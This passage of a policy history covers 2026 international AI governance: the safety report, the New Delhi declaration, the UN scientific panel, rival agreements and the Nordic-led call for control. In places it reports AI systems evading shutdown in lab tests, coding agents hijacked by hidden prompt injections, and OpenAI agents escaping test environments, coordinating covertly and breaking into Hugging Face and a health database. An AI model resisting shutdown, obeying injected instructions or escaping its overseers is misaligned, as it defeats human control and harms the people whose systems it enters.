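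Americans continued to work on the report without their government. The writing group included researchers from Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Princeton. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft. But the report lost its official channel into the government of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

### The declaration in New Delhi

India published the declaration of its AI Impact Summit on 21 February, a day late. On 20 February, Vaishnaw told reporters that it had more than 70 signatories and that he was "trying to maximise the number", according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). Kratsios spoke the same day, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported, and the American news site Common Dreams took his speech to mean that the United States would not sign.

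The United States did sign the declaration, as did Britain and China. The copy posted online by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, including Russia and Iran, as well as the European Union and a UN fund for agriculture. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) gives 86 countries, and the Indian information portal Vikaspedia gives 91 countries and organisations, so a few governments probably joined late. All three totals are far higher than the 58 countries that signed in Paris. Of the 29 countries with a member on the scientific report's panel, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list.

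China's endorsement took very little effort. The summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year, and one participant called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*.

The declaration has seven themes, including wider access to AI, science, job skills and energy efficiency. Under most of them, the governments "take note" of a new initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a playbook on training workers. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The declaration does not use the words "safety" or "risk", or mention the International AI Safety Report or the United Nations. It names none of the dangers, from misinformation to new pathogens, on which Khaleej Times described a cautious tone. Its closest reference to them is a remark that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important".

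India had left out tests of models, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commitments to act when a model crosses one, all of which its own minister, Vaishnaw, had praised in his foreword to the scientific report.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from 10 February, matches the final text except for small corrections and a blank space for the signatories' names. The Indian hosts therefore did not rewrite the text at the last minute to win the Americans over. But that draft was already a revision, and American officials could have asked for changes before then.

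Critics thought the broad support was a bad sign. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told AFP that the American endorsement showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". But Stuart Russell, a senior adviser to Bengio's report, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and wanted governments to build binding law on them.

The scientific report had its own hour-long session at the summit. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records that Bengio discussed it on 20 February with Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and others. Bengio considered the rise of agents the most important change since the previous edition, because an agent may work for hours or days with access to the internet and people's passwords and much less oversight than a chatbot. Alondra Nelson, another of his senior advisers, called for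 more political will to act on the findings.

The discussion then turned to sovereignty. Teo thought it unrealistic for a country to build AI entirely on its own. Kratsios had said much the same, but concluded that countries should buy American technology and run it under their own control. Bengio concluded that they needed partnerships and international agreements, with ways to check compliance.

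Bengio also suggested that scientists could set out policy options and their likely consequences without choosing between them. Governments might be more reluctant to back a future edition that did this, because a list of options would make it easier for critics at home to ask a minister why he had taken none of them.

### Why the United States signed one text and not the other

Brookings, a Washington think tank, read the endorsement in New Delhi as a hint that the administration could accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes all the references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. This explains the signature in New Delhi well enough, but it doesn't explain why the United States did not back the report, because that backing was also voluntary and non-binding.

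The two texts differ much more in content than in legal force. The table also includes the Paris declaration, which the United States had refused to sign a year earlier.

| | Paris declaration, February 2025 | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks of AI | Not mentioned | The main subject | Not mentioned |
| United Nations work on AI | Supported | Mentioned as complementary | Not mentioned |
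| "Inclusive" and "sustainable" AI | In the title | Not a theme | Neither word appears |
| United States | Refused | Not listed | Endorsed |
| Britain | Refused | Listed | Endorsed |
| China | Endorsed | Listed | Endorsed |

The United States could sign India's text without changing its stated positions, because the text avoided nearly everything that had annoyed Washington in Paris. It referred to energy efficiency where the French text had referred to sustainability, and it included a commitment to respect national sovereignty. The news site MeriTalk pointed out that the text's support for "industry-led voluntary measures" matched the administration's positions.

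The lack of American backing for the report is harder to explain. The administration may have disliked the content. Kratsios attacked policy that focuses on "safety and speculative risks", and Bengio's team had just narrowed the report to emerging risks, for which the evidence is often thin. But the team also dropped bias and the environment, which are close to the subjects that the administration wanted to remove from American guidance on AI risk, so an official who disliked the first edition had less to object to in the second. An American panel member with a strong objection could also have asked for a printed dissent, as Ireland's did in 2024.

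A general American retreat from international bodies would better explain the timing. The Trump administration had a representative on the panel in July 2025, and on 7 January 2026 it announced its withdrawal from the IPCC and dozens of other bodies. The AI report published four weeks later did not list the United States as a backer. People also cite the American exits from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, which took effect that January. Those are weaker evidence, because Trump had ordered both on his first day in office a year earlier, and the United States was still on the AI panel six months after that. They also involved legal obligations or membership fees, which the report does not impose.

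But the retreat was far from complete. Besides signing in New Delhi, the United States used the summit to announce a new AI fund at the World Bank, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In July it also sent an adviser to speak at a United Nations meeting on AI, Tanner and colleagues report.

The remaining explanation is that the administration wanted to protect American AI companies. Kratsios boasted in New Delhi that the four largest planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and most of his speech was a sales pitch for their products. Abel Torres, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed the delegation's rejection of global governance. However, the companies had no evident objection to this report, which contained no rules and which several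 of the largest had helped review.

Three pieces of evidence would help to tell these explanations apart:

| Evidence | If the content was the problem | If international bodies were the problem | If the aim was to protect industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| American comments on the drafts | They dispute findings | They are few or technical | They dispute passages on rules and company practices |
| How the government treats the same dangers at home | It plays them down | It may act on them | It avoids burdening companies |
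| How it treats international texts that leave the dangers out | It may sign | It refuses | It signs if they favour industry |

The comments on the drafts would be by far the best evidence, if either side released them. The administration's actions at home provide some evidence of how seriously it took the dangers. In June 2026 Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews of new models. The government also restricted two of Anthropic's models over security concerns and lifted the restrictions at the end of that month, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An administration that thought the dangers imaginary, or put its companies' freedom above everything else, would be unlikely to do this. This evidence is imperfect, because models had become more capable since February and officials may have changed their minds.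 The signature in New Delhi is evidence against a blanket refusal to join anything international.

None of the three explanations works very well alone. In the first half of 2026 the administration signed an international text that left out the dangers of AI, and it acted on some of those dangers at home. It did not put its name to an international text about those dangers. This pattern would make sense if officials feared that foreign governments would use an agreed account of the risks to demand common rules, as the Americans had feared with the IPCC's report in 2018. This is an inference from a handful of decisions, which different people in Washington may have made for unrelated reasons.

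Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, and according to Nextgov he said the government had not yet decided how to do so.

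## Spring and summer 2026: a United Nations report and rival agreements

In February 2026, days after the second International AI Safety Report appeared without American backing, the United States asked the UN General Assembly for a recorded vote on the members of a different scientific panel, which had not yet met or published anything. By the end of July, the panel had delivered its first report, governments had discussed the report in Geneva, and groups of states led by the United States and by China had signed separate agreements.

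### How the UN panel came about

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, along with a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one report a year, and may add briefs on single topics. Their mandate excludes military AI. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

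The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the final text, the Secretary-General recommends candidates from an open call and the General Assembly appoints them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. The United States therefore did not force a vote at that stage.

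The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that António Guterres, the Secretary-General, chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member's links with a state-owned bank. The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

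The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the UN had not been transparent in choosing the panel's members. Since the panel had no findings to dispute yet, she could only be objecting to the institution and its members. This makes it more likely that the United States also left its name off the International AI Safety Report because it dislikes international bodies, not because it disputes the science.

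She also said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition in this century. But the panel has no power to regulate, and its reports are equally available to China and the United States.

Voting in favour revealed much less about a government, because it meant approving a list of experts before anyone knew what they would write. That commits a state to even less than backing a finished report.

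### What the panel found

The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The members first met in March and held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. According to the UN transcript of the launch on 1 July, Ressa said they had written the text in about a month and a half.

Much of the panel's report covers the same topics as the International AI Safety Report, such as the speed of progress and the lack of any guarantee that AI will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel was especially worried about agents because existing oversight is designed on the assumption that an identifiable person is involved in each decision. Agents are also easy to hijack. Attackers who hid instructions in documents read by widely used coding agents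 got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

The panel had a broader mandate than Bengio's other team, which it used to look at benefits. In India, AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients it found. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher during practice than students without AI, but lower in a later test. An AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and reduced the harm to later test scores.

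Most research on AI's effects covers rich countries and the English language, but the panel also gave examples of harm from elsewhere. One machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with at least 7 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, changed intravenous antibiotics to intravenous insecticides. Across 11 countries of the global South, people had used AI to turn pictures of an estimated 1.2 million children into sexual images.

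The panel argued that access to AI is only part of the divide between countries, because most depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. It cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

The panel also adopted the idea of the evidence dilemma, which it considered serious "but not insurmountable". It described partial solutions such as monitoring models after release and giving outside evaluators deeper access to them. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found that people rarely measure what these instruments do in practice. A government that accepted all the findings about danger would therefore still have little scientific help in choosing a response.

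### Why the panel recommends nothing

Journalists at the launch kept asking why the report contained no recommendations. The formal reason was that the General Assembly had asked for a "non-prescriptive" report. Bengio added that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, as had happened to some extent in the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. Ressa thought a report without prescriptions was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

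An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had spent years describing climate change without recommending anything, and that this hadn't worked. Bengio replied that the UN had given the political task to the Global Dialogue, and that scientists, including both co-chairs, argue for policies elsewhere under their own names.

The separation is less clean in the text than the co-chairs suggested. The United Nations report states that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and it describes a UN-based platform as a promising option for regular talks between AI developers, states and scientists. Both statements are advice, though mild, and an administration that thinks the UN should stay out of AI would object to the second.

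Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to agree on them. Their agreement is a reason to take the warnings seriously, but requiring it also means the text may leave out what some members consider most important.

### The dispute over independence

On 8 July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked what protects the panel from industry and from governments. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the idea. They said they had no evidence of capture. Their complaint was that readers had to take the panel's independence on trust:

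- The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund) but gives no amounts or conditions.
- It publishes no declarations of its members' interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency puts those of its experts in a searchable database.
- It warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models, yet relies on such evidence for many of its claims about what AI can do.
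- It presents a smooth consensus, although its mandate is to document disagreements too.

The report already addressed part of this. Each panel member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who helped draft the report answered to the panel on content. The panel states that it had full discretion over what to include, and the General Assembly's resolution gives governments no right to approve any of the text, although Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could filter it as they do the IPCC's summaries. The resolution also requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and while they serve.

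It does not require anyone to publish those disclosures, however, so the complaint about transparency is still valid. In February, Britain had asked the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures. The complaint about consensus is not fair on AI's economic effects, where the panel reports forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. It is fair on loss of control, because the panel gives little idea of how its members differ on the subject, on which contributors to the International AI Safety Report had disagreed widely.

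### Two scientific reports with different mandates

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Who chooses the authors | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints |
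| Governments' part in the text | Their nominees comment on drafts | None |
| Countries named as backers | 29 in 2026 | None |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila | A UN office for digital technology |

The UN panel gives governments nothing to sign, so they do not have to decide each year whether to endorse its report, and a public refusal cannot overshadow it as one did Bengio's in February. But without signatures, the report's existence reveals little about any government's intentions.

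The findings of the two reports overlap a good deal, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, because Bengio leads both efforts and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points. The panel may be short-lived, since the General Assembly can reconsider its terms in 2027.

### The Geneva dialogue

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The dialogue was open to all 193 UN members, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers attended. The American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's speaker warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres asked for a pledge on child safety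 and for data centres to run entirely on renewable energy by 2030. He also asked for controls on autonomous weapons, although military AI is outside the dialogue's remit.

The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary that governments neither negotiated nor had to endorse. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw agreement on AI's promise for development and on the need to close divides between countries, protect human rights and children, and cooperate. The dialogue's May 2027 meeting in New York may be a more revealing test, because its co-chairs have to consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

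The consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, were more informative than the summary. The ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency) reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries obtain the computing power, data, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

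This does not mean that governments dismissed safety. The questionnaire, reproduced in the OECD's submission (OECD, 2026), let each respondent choose up to four of seven themes, so a government could choose both. Most UN members are also developing countries, and their priorities would dominate the governments' ranking if they responded in proportion to their numbers.

Their priorities make sense. A country with no frontier developer cannot make frontier models safer by accepting limits, but more computing power and trained staff would help it immediately. Some of that capacity would also improve safety. The UN panel found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and finding these failures requires evaluators who speak those languages.

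Some people in poorer countries rank priorities differently from their governments. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission from civil society groups, asked for agreement on "AI red lines", uses of AI that nobody should accept. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) put safety first and cited the International AI Safety Report. Views in the consultation therefore differed between governments and other groups as much as between rich and poor countries.

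The ranking suggests that many governments will want to know what they get in return for supporting safety agreements. A poor state gives up almost nothing by signing a statement about catastrophic risk, but signing doesn't bring it any chips or engineers.

### What governments signed that summer

The G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June. Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies joined them for a working lunch. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting minors online, which covered making chatbots age-appropriate. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers, which had been updated only the month before.

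The United States then hosted a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June for Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten new partners joined the initiative's declaration: five from Latin America (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), four from Europe (Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the EU itself) and Kazakhstan. That brought the total to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity. (An American official put its supporters at "more than 20" on the first day, so some may have signed later.)

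Jacob Helberg of the State Department said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than primarily through restriction. His colleague Christopher Landau wanted to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" at the United Nations and at China's planned World AI Cooperation Organization, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

China's premier had proposed that organization in 2025. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with Shanghai as the tentative headquarters. Guterres, President Xi Jinping and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended the conference, according to the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026).

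| | AI opportunity statement | Pax Silica declaration | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | United States | China |
| Signatories | 35 | 24 | 29 |
| Form | Joint statement | Non-binding declaration | Agreement to found an organisation |
| Subject | Policies that favour growth | Secure supply chains | Help for countries building their own AI |
| Benefits offered | Partnership in general terms | Grants, and faster shipment of chips and minerals | Cooperation on computing, open technology and security |

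None of the three is known to limit what any company may build. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, they offer signatories benefits, although these were modest or vague at first. The State Department expected to give three Pax Silica projects between $1 million and $50 million each. The maximum total, $150 million, is less than the cost of developing one leading model. The first project is a system to track and speed up shipments, starting in Panama's ports.

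China's offer is closer to what governments ranked first in the UN's consultation. But participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called the new organization more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. It had no Western members and few African ones, although it promises to narrow the gap between rich and poor. The same participants thought Chinese companies had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing free models than the Chinese government had through diplomacy.

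### Dependence on other countries' models

Almost all leading models come from American or Chinese companies, so other governments need access to technology that a foreign government can switch off. In June, as Tucker and colleagues describe, an export-control directive from the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. The Pax Silica summit took place during the suspension, so governments were joining a partnership with the United States while it withheld two of the best American models. According to Tanner and colleagues, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access.

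Fear of losing access to American models could discourage a state from signing a text that its supplier dislikes, even if Washington made no threats. In an invented example, a country would gain 10 units of benefit from backing a safety agreement and suffer 500 units of harm from losing access. A 2 per cent chance of retaliation would then cancel the whole benefit.

There is little sign that this has happened so far. In February, 117 states, including close American allies, voted for the UN panel over the objection of the United States, and none is known to have lost access as a result. They may have judged that Washington could hardly punish so many countries over a list of scientists. A binding limit on American companies would be a harder test, but nobody has proposed one to these states.

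Dependence may also make governments keener on international rules. The suspension followed no procedure that a foreign government could predict or appeal against. When Bengio and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June, while the models were unavailable, member states asked many questions about sovereignty and the concentration of power. A state that fears arbitrary decisions in Washington or Beijing has reason to prefer an agreed rule, even a strict one, if that rule protects its access to the models.

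Countries can avoid losing access by using models with downloadable weights, since nobody can withdraw a copy they already have. Some firms outside China had begun to use Chinese models because American ones were less accessible or more expensive. But users can strip the safeguards from such models, and a country that relies on them still depends on the developer to release the next version freely. Participants in the Brookings discussion noticed that Chinese developers were becoming less open under commercial pressure. The UN panel thought that countries might have to form coalitions to pool the money, data and computing power for alternatives.

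### Choosing among forums

In the summer of 2026, a government that wanted to appear active on AI could speak in Geneva, sign an agreement in Washington or Shanghai, or join the AI for Good Global Commission, a new body of about 44 members, including heads of state, UN officials and technology executives. A state can therefore choose the text that requires the least and still claim to be taking part in AI governance. The organisers also compete for signatures, which tempts them to require less. India had delayed its declaration in February to collect more signatures, and the text did not mention severe risks.

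The UN panel called the existing forums "thematic, partial and ad hoc". Some campaigners think the UN has added to the problem. The Manushya Foundation's *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* calls the panel redundant because UNESCO and the ITU already cover the same issues.

States' actions that summer only partly fit this worry. El Salvador joined Pax Silica in June, at the summit where Landau dismissed AI governance at the United Nations as a myth. Less than two weeks later, El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the UN's dialogue in Geneva. Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica, and its president was in Shanghai three weeks later. Such governments were taking part in several forums more than choosing between them, which is sensible for a country that wants chips from one side and free models from the other. No one offered a strict text that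 summer, so the agreements signed in Washington and Shanghai had no stricter text to compete with. The danger is that if someone offers one later, governments will point to the easier agreements instead of signing it.

Others see advantages in many forums. The OECD supports the UN's dialogue and offers to help make different countries' approaches compatible, and the G7's reporting framework can use the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. A smaller group can work out the technical details before a universal body takes them up. Ideas can also spread without a signed agreement. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that the International AI Safety Report's three classes of risk now appear in Chinese AI law. The co-chairs in Geneva asked for existing initiatives to complement one another and held a closing session, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", on how they might do so.

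This works best for definitions, tests and incident reports, where one forum can adopt what another has produced and everybody gains. It works less well for limits on powerful models, because a limit agreed in one group does little if the main developers belong to another. None of the three groups that signed agreements that summer included both the United States and China. One participant in the Brookings discussion thought the UN could at best coordinate bodies that already exist. Participants expected little of substance from the General Assembly in September unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when a freely downloadable model causes an incident.

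## September 2026: AI incidents, a call for control and a US-China channel

In July 2026, the month governments met in Geneva to discuss the first UN report on AI, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the company's test environments. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN Scientific Panel described the incident in a short brief as the General Assembly opened its new session in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from a New York University research centre. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

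Loss of control had been the most speculative danger in the scientific reports. The July incident was much less serious than a loss of control, but it gave any government that had been waiting for it some evidence that agents could escape from their developers.

### Warnings from the industry

People who build AI also asked governments to step in. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that several American industry leaders called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development because they thought AI might soon improve itself and people might lose control of it. More than 1,200 AI workers signed a more cautious statement, described in Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*. They wanted governments to develop the tools to slow down automated AI research before anyone needed them, but they did not want an immediate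 pause.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, seems to have taken the warnings at least as seriously as the incidents. He told the Norwegian news agency NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, "we would have intervened". NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) adds that Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had published a warning the week before, and that Støre was in close contact with colleagues abroad about AI.

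Such warnings may be self-interested. Vance had argued in Paris that large companies ask for safety rules to hold back smaller rivals, and a coordinated slowdown would suit a company that is already ahead. But a company that is afraid of the technology, and would slow down if its competitors did, might ask for the same thing, and an outsider can't easily tell these motives apart. Støre's comparison applies in both cases, because a government would want to investigate an arms manufacturer that gave such a warning, whatever its motives.

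### What Norway and Finland proposed

On 21 September, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a statement with other leaders. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and to the warnings of scientists and executives. They made three demands:

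1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before a model is deployed. Independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
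3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It should be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross thresholds of capability.

No summit declaration since Bletchley had gone as far as mandatory testing. The Call also brought back the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul and added that governments would meet when a model crossed one, though it names no threshold and adds no step beyond the meeting.

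The leaders also demanded more of others than of themselves, so the Call is an unusually specific declaration but not yet a pledge. Testing becomes mandatory only when a legislature or regulator requires it, and no signatory promised to introduce such a law at home. On the third point, the leaders asked UN members to "explore" an institution, without setting a date or a budget.

Most of the signatories have no companies that build frontier models, so mandatory testing would mainly affect American and Chinese developers. This makes the Call weaker evidence that its signatories would accept economic harm. Signing was riskier politically than economically. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU had joined Washington's Pax Silica initiative in June, hoping for better access to chips and models. Three months later, despite their dependence on American technology, all four signed the Call,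 which the American government was bound to dislike.

### Who signed and who did not

Accounts of the number of signatories differ because the list grew. At the launch it had 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, as well as the Commission.
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

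The Dutch government published the Call a day later. By then, 21 countries had joined, according to *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Call remained open to other leaders.

Only ten of the 20 countries on the Call's first list had a member on the panel of the International AI Safety Report. Norway and Finland, which led the Call, did not. About two thirds of the 29 countries that backed the report in February were not on the list, although the Call drew a practical conclusion from the same dangers. Some of them may not have had time to decide, but the gap is what one would expect if backing a report takes much less political will than asking for mandatory tests.

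The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent. Two of these governments had plans of their own, so the absences should not be read as indifference to AI risk. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency, Stanciuc reports. In November Britain also agreed to work with Norway on testing advanced models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations, but the ministers said they would look for ways to make the two countries' initiatives reinforce each other.

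Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. France had called the Security Council meeting on AI that week, and in November it published its own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that countries must themselves be able to audit AI models. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he also said a race to develop frontier models was under way and that France intended to take part.

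France may not have signed because it preferred leading an initiative to joining one, or because it wanted to protect Mistral from mandatory tests, as it had tried to do when it opposed binding rules in 2023. Both explanations fit its decision equally well. Germany, which had also opposed the 2023 rules, did sign the Call.

### Trump at the General Assembly

According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate, up from five statements four years earlier. The count shows that leaders thought the subject important, but it shows little about what they would do. Guterres wanted the leading AI countries to share information on emerging risks, and he wanted a multilateral framework with independent oversight to manage those risks.

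On 22 September, the day after the Call appeared, Donald Trump told the assembly that his government was completely opposed to putting AI under the control of any "globalist scheme". He said he would not "stifle growth" of something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". His government would watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice, he said, and he wanted to rename it "super intelligence". *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) described him as wanting to keep racing towards undisputed leadership.

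These remarks support the economic argument more directly than anything the United States had said about the Paris declaration or the International AI Safety Report. Trump gave growth and leadership as reasons for refusing control, and he spoke after others had asked for mandatory tests and an international institution, which could slow a company down. But he also objected to "globalist" schemes, and that objection would apply even to an institution that had no effect on growth. His speech therefore doesn't show which objection, the economic or the "globalist" one, would have been enough by itself for him to refuse.

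In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) argued that the administration was isolated in insisting on faster development without ground rules, and that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position. This describes the speeches fairly but the signatures less accurately, since most other major AI powers had not signed the Call either.

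### The Security Council

The Security Council met on 23 September to discuss frontier AI, with France's foreign minister in the chair. It was the council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in biology, chemistry and computing.

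Michael Kratsios, now speaking for the White House in a forum with real powers, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had also rejected global governance in New Delhi, but this time he left more room for dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation describes China's position as the opposite of his.

The experts and executives who briefed the meeting wanted more cooperation than Kratsios did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals:

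- Yoshua Bengio proposed a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements that promote AI designed to be safe.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted secure channels through which governments and technical experts could warn each other of new threats. Companies, he said, should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe.
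- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluating models and verifying agreements.

Altman and Amodei run two of the companies that American policy is supposed to protect. If the administration mainly wanted to spare companies from rules, it would probably be at least interested in rules that the companies themselves propose. Their proposals therefore weaken that explanation for American refusals and suggest that objections to international authority matter more. But the administration may care about other American companies, or may share Vance's suspicion of such proposals.

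### Why China did not sign

China has little objection in principle to international oversight of AI, provided it happens within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China did not sign the Call, even though the third demand seems close to what China supports, because it is addressed to UN members and builds on existing mechanisms.

Several reasons are plausible, though all are inferred. Oversight within the UN is a general idea, and China would have a large say in what it meant because it has a veto in the Security Council and many partners in the General Assembly. The Call was a finished text from a mostly European group. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a Chinese account linked to the state broadcaster, lists full Chinese participation in AI discussions and a hearing for more countries among the aims of talks with Washington.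 A government with those aims would rather write a text itself than endorse someone else's.

The first demand was also more intrusive than anything China had accepted, since independent evaluators would need enough access to Chinese companies' models to assess their risks. China had not joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which favoured outside evaluations. The timing was also poor, because Xi was due to begin a state visit to Washington on 23 September, and signing would have meant publicly siding against his host on AI two days earlier.

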